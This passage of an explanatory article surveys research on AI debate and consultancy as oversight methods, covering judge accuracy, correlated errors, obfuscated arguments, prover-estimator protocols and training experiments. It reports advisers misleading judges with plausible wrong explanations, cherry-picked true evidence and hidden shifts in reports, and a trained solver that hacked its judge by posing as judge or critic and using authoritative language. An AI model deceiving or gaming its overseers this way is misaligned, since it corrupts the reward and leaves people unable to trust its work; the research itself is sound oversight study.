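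The persuasion techniques did no more harm than the plain justifications. Even when judges had called a wrong answer definitely incorrect, they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time if it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% if it came with empty filler text. The difficulty of some questions doesn't explain the whole effect. On 70 easy questions, the judges' own answers were right 93.2% of the time, yet persuasive arguments cut their rejection rate for deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

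The effect of reading an explanation varied a lot between models. The rate at which the eight open models rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average. For four of the six proprietary models, it fell by 4 to 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they read an explanation, though explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of images. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not reliably. The conservative instruction raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point.

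One of the tests is directly relevant to partial access. On questions about objects in photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 57.5% when they saw an explanation alone, and 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named. So an adviser that boxed the grey cap and called it a helmet might convince more judges, although the box adds no evidence that the object is a helmet. It would be safer to show the judge the patch without the adviser's label.

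This is no reason to withhold images from judges. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, the judges nearly always got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each judge also read only one side's explanation, as in a consultancy where the judge asks no questions, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have judged if an opponent had drawn a box around the ribs.

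### Errors that both advisers share

An opponent is little help if it makes the same mistake. If both advisers take the grey cap for a helmet, both will answer four. Researchers who hold debates only on questions where the advisers disagree will then skip this question, and in a proposer-critic debate the critic will approve the wrong answer. If the experimenter assigns one adviser the correct answer, three, the judge will at least hear a case for it, but that adviser also sees four helmets and can't say which one is a cap. Consultancy has the same problem, because the judge will hear the answer four whichever model it consults.

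Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, and both get the same 80 questions (8%) wrong. Each is also wrong on 120 questions that the other gets right, so they disagree on 240 questions and are both right on the remaining 680.

| Judge's accuracy on the 240 disagreements | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 800 |
| 60% | 824 |
| 80% | 872 |
| 100% | 920 |

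A judge that decides by coin toss does no better than one model alone. A perfect judge gets 92% right, which is the limit for any judge that only settles disagreements, because it never sees the 80 errors the models share.

If the models' errors were independent, they would share only 20% × 20%, or 4%. In general, if each model has an error rate *e* and the correlation between their errors is *k*, then

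shared errors = *e*² + *k* × *e*(1 − *e*)

With *e* at 0.2, a shared rate of 8% means a correlation of 0.25, which is realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports the same correlation for pairs of models judging a fixed set of claims, and the pairs wrongly agreed on 13.3% of the false ones. The researchers also tried probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its written verdict. Wrong agreement fell to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts.

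Better models may not solve this. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Suppose the error rate in the example halves to 10% while the correlation doubles to 0.5. The two models now share errors on 5.5% of questions, so the ceiling rises to 94.5%. But one model alone gets 90%, so a perfect judge could add at most 4.5 points, down from 12.

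An opponent with different training might catch some shared errors. Otherwise, someone has to check even the answers both advisers agree on. In the helmet case, that means looking at the photograph.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Sometimes an honest debater knows that an answer is wrong but can't show where the argument for it fails. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems in which the debaters and judges were people. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only reply that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge can't easily tell a flawed argument from a correct one.

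To build such an argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it. The adviser defending four helmets might say:

1. The rider on the left belongs to the same club as the three riders in helmets.
2. If that rider belongs to the club, that rider is wearing a helmet.

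The opponent can see the cap, so it knows that one of these claims is false. But the photograph doesn't show who belongs to the club, so the opponent can't tell which. The adviser can then support each claim with two more of the same kind, which makes four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checks a claim at random will almost certainly find it true.

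With a photograph, the opponent could ignore the club and describe the ribs. The opponent gets stuck if the rules make it dispute one of the other side's claims, or if the judge can't follow the opponent's own reason. Barnes and Christiano thought the second problem would be a serious obstacle. Experts often rely on concepts they have learned from experience, and an argument that a layperson could check without those concepts may be extremely long. The debaters laid out less than half of one honest argument about physics, and that part alone had about 30 steps. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater.

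Consultancy has the same weakness, and no one tells the judge that the conclusion is wrong. A judge in a debate does hear this, but the warning is weak evidence because a dishonest debater could give it too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could verify an argument only if the argument was short enough to check or could survive a few mistakes.

### Odds instead of objections

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose changing the opponent's job as a remedy. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to give reasonable odds, not find the flaw in her argument.

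1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob estimates the probability that it is true.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller ones that support it.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the smaller claims.
4. If his new estimates don't fit his old one, Alice gains points for having predicted the direction of the error and loses points for having predicted the opposite.
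5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. Once the claim is small enough, a person decides whether it is true, and the points depend on how far Bob's last estimate was from that verdict.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob can find it. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. She gains very little, because she can't show that any of his odds are unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find suitable odds with an amount of computation comparable to Alice's, as long as she splits each claim into only a few parts, because the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of parts.

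However, an honest Alice can lose to the same tactic. Suppose her conclusion depends on 40 claims all being true, and Bob gives each an independent 98% chance. The conclusion then has only about a 45% chance of being true, although none of his estimates looks unfair. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore applies only to stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each supporting claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. ρ is 4 in the earlier example, where two thirds of the papers support a claim and a majority would be enough, and 40 for an argument that needs all 40 claims.

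Stability determines how useful the protocol is, but not how safe it is. Bob can defeat a false argument on average whether or not it is stable, but the protocol will reject some true answers because the only arguments for them are not stable enough. The original proof used an incorrect definition of stability, which the July 2026 version of the paper corrects. Even so, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays.

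Li and colleagues removed both of these limits in October 2026. They apply the two rules from the example of the papers, a random check and a ban on overly sensitive arguments, at every level of the argument. Each time Alice splits a claim into parts, she says which are true, and she loses if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with higher odds for those that matter more to the conclusion, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. After an agreed number of rounds, a person checks the part that remains.

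Bob can pick answers at random, without knowing which one is false. If Alice's claim is false, each pick lands on another false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, so 191 runs give at least a 95% chance. Each run needs one human judgment, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 judgments if every claim had 99 parts.

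Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it uses only people's verdicts and no information about how they reach them. When all the parts must be true, ρ equals the number of parts, and checking parts at random saves no work over checking them all. This applies to the club argument, where each split has two parts, so ρ is 2, but ten rounds of splitting bring the number of checks to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 again.

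These protocols therefore suit conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence. The ribs, the folded edge and the missing strap all suggest a cap, so the conclusion would survive a mistake about one of them. A long mathematical proof usually fails if one step is wrong, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical steps. Both protocols are still theoretical, and neither group has tried its protocol on language models.

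### True evidence, chosen to mislead

Verified quotations and real patches of an image stop an adviser from inventing evidence, but the adviser still chooses what to show. In a small enough patch, the top of the grey cap might look as smooth as plastic. An adviser defending four could send that patch, and the judge would see only genuine evidence. A consultant could easily mislead the judge this way. In a debate, the opponent can respond with the patch that shows the ribs, if the rules allow it.

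Barnes and Christiano found that the rules of a debate can keep an honest debater from exposing a misleading argument. In their structured debates, the honest debater had to pick one of the opponent's claims to dispute, which didn't help when every claim was true and only the overall impression was false. They fixed this by also letting debaters dispute which answer was better, given all the claims in the round.

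An opponent has less reason to object when the misleading impression concerns something other than the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The adviser proves that it is, but chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. In the helmet case, an adviser could argue correctly that the answer is three while repeatedly mentioning that the riders without helmets wear a delivery company's jackets. The judge would get the count right but think less of the company. Judge accuracy doesn't measure such side impressions, which can arise in both debate and consultancy.

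Holland and colleagues analysed a formal debate in which one adviser reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any report that is clearly wrong. The first adviser secretly shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact that has nothing to do with the verdict. If the shifts are small enough, the opponent has no grounds for a challenge, and the first adviser's chance of winning hardly changes. But the information the shifts convey about the hidden fact grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift size, until it levels off. An adviser that halves its shifts to avoid notice therefore needs about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount of information.

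A partial repair is to let the opponent challenge a run of reports as well as a single one. Honest errors tend to cancel out over many reports, while a deliberate shift in one direction doesn't. With a window of 100 reports, the opponent can detect shifts about a tenth of the size it could detect in a single report. Under the conditions of the theorem for this method, an honest adviser with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and one whose shifts are large enough to detect wins at most one time in 150. The judge has to do more checking, and smaller shifts still go undetected. The method also needs a correct value to compare each report with, and none exists for choices such as how often an adviser should mention a jacket.

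## What the judge must be able to do

Most remedies for misleading advisers give the judge more to do, such as examining a patch of the photograph, ruling on the last claim in a long argument, or comparing a series of reports with the correct values. If the judge does these tasks badly, better advisers may not help. Carro and colleagues open their 2026 paper with a saying among trial lawyers that cases are won or lost in jury selection.

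Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, found some support for this view. They had 13 language models judge one another's debates, and gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. On questions about common misconceptions, models with more general ability were better judges but no better as debaters. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, and on a fourth neither rating changed much with general ability. More capable models probably did no better as debaters because extra skill helps a model argue for the false answer as well as the true one. But each set had only 20 questions, so the experiment could have missed the benefit that Khan and colleagues found from more persuasive debaters.

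Engels and colleagues also estimated how well debate would work against advisers rated 400 points above the judge in general ability. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model rated 400 points higher should win about 10 votes in 11. Even with the best number of intermediate models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one, they estimated that oversight would succeed only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This estimate extends the trends well beyond the data, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart.

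### Asking and weighing

In a consultancy, the judge has to guess what the adviser has left out and ask the question that brings it out. The helmet judge failed at this because it never asked about the surface of the grey object. In a debate, the opponent should supply the missing point, but the judge then has to weigh two accounts and check the point on which they conflict. Kenton and colleagues' judges failed at this when they got logic puzzles wrong after the honest debater had shown them the flaw.

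The first study in *Confirmation bias* shows how hard it is to ask the right questions. Participants received written advice based on what seemed to work for participants in Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The advice was to ask for specific facts before asking for an answer, and to put each possible answer to the model as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation between questions. A reset makes it harder for the model to stay consistent, because it no longer has access to what it said before. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the model's own 75%.

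Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. On 72 of these questions, the participant still ended with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had simply switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, or about a fifth of all 192, questioning exposed the model's error, because the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways.

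Model judges may gain even less from asking questions. Elasky and colleagues left questions from the judge out of their experiments after they found no significant effect on accuracy in a preliminary test with one model.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues made the most careful study of the debate judge's task. They used 976 programming problems, which could be graded with hidden tests, and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judge saw everything the advisers saw. The baseline was an open consultancy, and the debates added a second copy of the adviser as a critic.

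| Adviser and judge | Task | Adviser alone | Judge alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

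The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

Macro-F1 is a measure that gives no credit for accepting everything. Suppose a judge correctly accepts *h* right solutions, correctly rejects *w* wrong ones, and makes *e* mistakes. Then

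macro-F1 = ½ × [2*h* / (2*h* + *e*) + 2*w* / (2*w* + *e*)]

If 60 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts all of them is 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375 because it rejects nothing. A judge that accepts 40 of the right solutions and rejects 20 of the wrong ones is also 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.583. But a judge that decides by coin toss scores about 0.49, well above the one that accepts everything, although neither can tell right from wrong. A consultancy that made judges too trusting could therefore look worse than it was.

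Comparing acceptance rates avoids this problem. Elasky and colleagues compare the judge's behaviour after seeing the solution alone and after also seeing the critic's opening position. Here *a* is again the chance that the judge accepts a right solution, and *b* is the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one.

| Adviser and judge | Change in *a* | Change in *b* | Change in *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
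| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 | +36.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 | +32.8 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 | +24.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −0.6 | +4.0 |

The critic made the first three judges much better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so their gains are real. It helped the first two mostly by giving them grounds to reject bad solutions, such as an input on which the program fails. Opus 4.5, by contrast, accepted too few good solutions without the critic, and the critic led it to accept more.

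Elasky and colleagues compared the three successful pairs with the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic scored clearly higher than the judge when each assessed the solution without help. In the small Qwen pair the critic led by less than a point, and in the gpt-oss pair it scored slightly lower than the judge, so these critics had little or nothing to add to the judge's own assessment. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them could not explain the difference, because this was true of all the models.

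The judges also treated their critics differently. The researchers used samples of transcripts to estimate how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked something itself instead of only summarising what the advisers had said.

| Adviser and judge | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate | Checked with the critic's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
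| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The gpt-oss judge could check solutions, and usually did when it heard from one adviser. When a critic also took part, the judge mostly stopped checking, as if the critic had already done it.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. But they tested only five pairs, and both conditions held in three and neither held in the other two. Because the conditions never occurred separately, we can't tell whether a judge that never checks would still gain from a much better critic, or whether checking helps when the critic is no better than the judge. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so something else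 about stronger models could explain the result.

In the successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own, so a developer who skipped the judge and believed the critic would have done about as well. It is harmless for the judge to add so little while the critic is trying to be right, as it was here. If the critic tried to mislead, the judge's own checking would be the main protection, and nobody tested whether that checking was good enough.

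### More speeches, more advisers or a better judge

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. For labelling answers, one independent critique seems to give most of the benefit of a debate without the rebuttals. This counts against the complexity argument, though these judges may not have needed a long exchange to check a single program or grid.

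Elasky and colleagues also checked whether debate won only because it used more computation. On the programming problems, they ran two consultants that each solved the problem and defended their own solution without seeing the other's. Adding the second consultant did not provide the benefit of a critic. With the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be chance. With the smaller pair, it fell significantly, from 0.694 to 0.638.

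In their most revealing test for the dispute over the judge, they kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the advisers. They also tried both judges with a simpler prompt.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
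| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

In these experiments, a better judge greatly improved consultancy but barely changed debate, so the judge's ability limited how well consultancy worked. Debate seems to have been limited by the critic's ability instead.

This seems to contradict Engels and colleagues, who found that debate did depend on the judge's ability. The rules probably explain the difference. In Engels and colleagues' debates, the two debaters always defended opposite answers, so the judge had to decide for itself which to believe. Elasky and colleagues' critic gave its honest opinion, and a judge could do well by adopting it. Debate spares a weak judge most of the work of evaluating answers only if one of the advisers is trustworthy and the judge knows which.

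Telling a judge to check an answer doesn't help if it checks badly, and a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the adviser's defence and to work through an example itself. The smaller Qwen judge did better in consultancy with a simpler prompt that left out these instructions. In a sample of debates where both advisers correctly said that a program worked, the judge had often invented a counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes, and overruled them. The simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse in nearly every format, partly because it produced more malformed verdicts.

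Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge before relying on a debate. A developer can compare how well each classifies answers, then read transcripts to see whether the judge checks the arguments. These tests require questions with known answers that resemble the real ones. Such questions may be hard to find for the tasks where oversight matters most.

### How people judge

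Carro and colleagues' experiment with human judges had 507 participants in five conditions, and each person judged a single case. Debate did almost 19 points better than consultancy on change in accuracy, but the debate group had started 10 points lower, so it finished only about 9 points higher. With roughly a hundred people per condition, a 9-point gap could easily be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence than the comparison between the groups.

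What people learned from a debate may also have helped them answer related questions. In another condition, participants read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as when they answered the question debated, but not significantly above chance.

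Human judges also had some idea of when they were right. In the debates where Carro and colleagues examined confidence, judges were 61.3% accurate overall, but 75.0% accurate when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Just over a quarter of verdicts met that threshold. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another brought no improvement.

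Prior opinions make the judge's work harder, as Rahman and colleagues found with claims about COVID-19. By their session counts, human judges sided with a consultant about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. In the 2023 story experiment, judges accepted only 13% of GPT-4's false answers. The rise from 13% to 63% could have several causes, since the later consultant, GPT-4o, was a stronger model and its judges had a fixed three rounds with it.

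People with mainstream views about the disease were no better at resisting a misleading consultant than sceptics were. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% kept it, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics. A sound general view may not be enough to judge a particular claim. Someone who believes that masks work still has to decide whether a homemade cloth mask filters the air as well as a surgical one. With debate, the mainstream group finished at 71.1% and the sceptics at 69.0%. Judges were also better calibrated with debate, although they were still overconfident.

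### Arguments aimed at the judge's weaknesses

A debate judge may give weight to the wrong things even after hearing both sides. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias. The new version relied on an early impression, included logical fallacies, used impressive jargon, or was just longer. Each of the 369 participants judged one of the 68 debates.

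The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. It worked for both true and false accusations. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own, so the experiment can't show which of them matter.

Two features of the design affect how far this result counts against debate. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, which selected for techniques likely to work. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, as an opponent in a real debate could. The result shows that people are open to manipulation when nobody exposes it, but it doesn't show how much an alert opponent would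 help.

Few judges noticed the manipulation themselves: 30% identified the side using it, and 11% identified the technique. Judges who identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Asking judges to look for physical evidence might help, but people who already do so may just be better at solving detective stories.

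Speaking order seemed to matter even more than the rewriting. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed for each story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier. Carro and colleagues guarded against this by preparing every debate in both orders.

### Why people and models might differ

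Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debates to human and model judges, and the models gained less from them. These are the results for model judges that had not been told what to believe, with the human result for comparison.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% (significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
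| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant) |

The simplest explanation is that the models already knew most of the answers. The questions were about real developments that their training data probably covered, so they had little to learn from a debate and more chances to be confused by it. Khan and colleagues' model judges, by contrast, gained a great deal from debates about stories they could not have known.

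To create more room for improvement, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a true or false general belief about the topic, which lowered the models' average starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by almost 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, but did little for the others. It moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward the belief it had been given, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. But an instructed belief is a poor substitute for a real one. The prompt told models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, and some may have put more weight on the first instruction.

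The size of the ability gap between judge and adviser might also matter. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the adviser in ability to learn from it, while small models like Gemma are too weak to follow the arguments. This fits Kenton and colleagues' mixed results, but it doesn't easily explain why human judges did well, since the gap between them and the adviser was presumably the largest. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that models trained mainly to answer questions directly may be unfamiliar with judging debates. The gpt-oss judge, which stopped checking when a critic appeared, may be an example.

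Models can sometimes judge as well as people. On the COVID-19 claims used by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B were about as accurate after a debate as the human judges, at roughly 70%. Qwen2.5-7B was 19 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. GPT-4o reached 78.5% when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human participants and let the debaters see them. It is unclear why this information would make a model more accurate.

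Rahman and colleagues also compared human and model verdicts on the same claims. The verdicts matched 67.9% of the time after debates, somewhat more than the 58% expected from two independent judges who are each right 70% of the time. Agreement was only 52.2% after consultancies, barely more than chance, so a consultancy's verdict seems to depend more on who is judging than a debate's does.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having people and models judge the same debates about facts that no model has seen, with both groups starting at the same accuracy. If the models gained as much as people, prior knowledge would account for most of the difference. If they didn't, researchers could read the transcripts to see whether the models had checked the disputed point or only summarised the speeches. It would also help to use critics from a different model family, because all five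 of Elasky and colleagues' pairs came from a single developer's models, and a judge may find it hardest to catch mistakes it would have made itself.

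## What happens when the models are trained to win

In most experiments so far, researchers prompted existing models to argue. But debate and open consultancy are meant for training, where the adviser changes in response to the judge's verdicts.

Suppose a judge tends to believe wrong answers when they sound confident. A prompted adviser benefits from this only when it happens to sound confident. Training has the adviser produce thousands of answers and reinforces whatever earned a reward, so the adviser learns to sound confident regularly. This is judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. Exploiting an error that rarely matters in prompted matches can become the adviser's main way of earning rewards.

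Training also changes how success is measured. After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the model's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so what matters is how often the model is right on its own. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, pointed out that earlier experiments had made supervisors more accurate, but not yet the models themselves.

### The first trained debaters

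Anthropic (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 on questions about stories that the judge could not read. Two copies of the model each wrote one argument, without seeing the other's. Each copy's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer. The researchers also trained the judge, using the correct answers to the training questions.

After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned something about weighing arguments. The debaters also won more often than earlier versions had. But the judge was not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge.

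*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used a frozen judge, one that stays the same while the advisers learn to convince it. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, initially had a weakness seen in earlier consultancy experiments. It agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were defending wrong answers. Before being frozen, it was fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments until its confidence better matched its accuracy.

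The advisers were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the rest of the match from each one and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. They trained consultants in the same way, but without an opponent.

Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. The consultants' win rate rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. Khan and colleagues found the same trend when they made debaters more persuasive without training them.

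The two kinds of adviser also learned different habits. Debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story after training as before. Consultants quoted 70% less, though this result was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech repeated quotations from their first. Debaters' win rates with GPT-4o as a new judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

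The experiment also included two stronger forms of consultancy.

| Procedure | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | One consultant's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, from advisers trained against each other | 77% |

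In an earlier account of the project, NYU's Alignment Research Group explained what each comparison measures. Averaging the two verdicts corrects for a judge that is generally too trusting or too suspicious. Putting both cases side by side lets the judge compare them directly. Only the last step, from 75% to 77%, depends on debaters training against an opponent and being able to answer it. So seven points of debate's nine-point lead over assigned consultancy came from the judge hearing both sides, which supports the critics who call assigned consultancy a weak baseline.

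Debate was still the only procedure in which training the advisers made the judge more accurate. The researchers suggest that an opposing argument helps the judge notice tactics such as repetition or claims without evidence, so training is less likely to reward them. But they assigned the answers the advisers had to defend, and half of those were wrong, so the advisers could learn to argue better without learning which answers to give.

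### Rewarding answers instead of arguments

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported on a model that chose its own answers. It was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it worked on competition mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The frozen judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. At first the model being trained did slightly worse than that, but it soon overtook the judge. Each debate had four steps:

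1. The solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short criticism.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward, *r*, is the share of the eight votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The solver and critic are the same model with different prompts, and training updates it in both roles. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, since debate is meant for tasks where nobody knows the answer.

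They compared this with training the solver without a critic. That one-player version is close to the training Roger proposed in *Open consultancy*, with a judge that asks no questions. In a third version, a program compared the solver's answers with the correct ones, which gave a rough upper limit on what training could achieve with error-free rewards.

### What the lone solver learned

With one player, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked early and then fell. The solver began adding comments to its solutions in which it posed as the judge or a critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge had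 not changed.

To measure how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If *a* and *b* are again the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, *c* is the share of answers that are right, and *p* is the share that the judge accepts, then

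MCC = (*a* − *b*) × √[*c*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))]

In an invented example, a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right both before and after it learns to hack the judge.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| After | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The reward has risen by about a third without any improvement in mathematics. A developer who saw only the reward would think the training was going well.

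Tricks like these may spread so easily because they work on almost any problem. The model earned much higher rewards on its training problems than on new ones when a program checked the answers, but the difference was much smaller when the judge decided. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all kinds of problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where hacking is rewarded could teach the model to hack on all kinds of problems.

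### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked slightly higher and then levelled off instead of falling.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.63% |
| Solver and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.74% |
| Solver alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.30% |

Perfect rewards would have added 4.67 points to the lone solver's peak, and debate added 2.11. So debate recovered

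(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45% of the gap.

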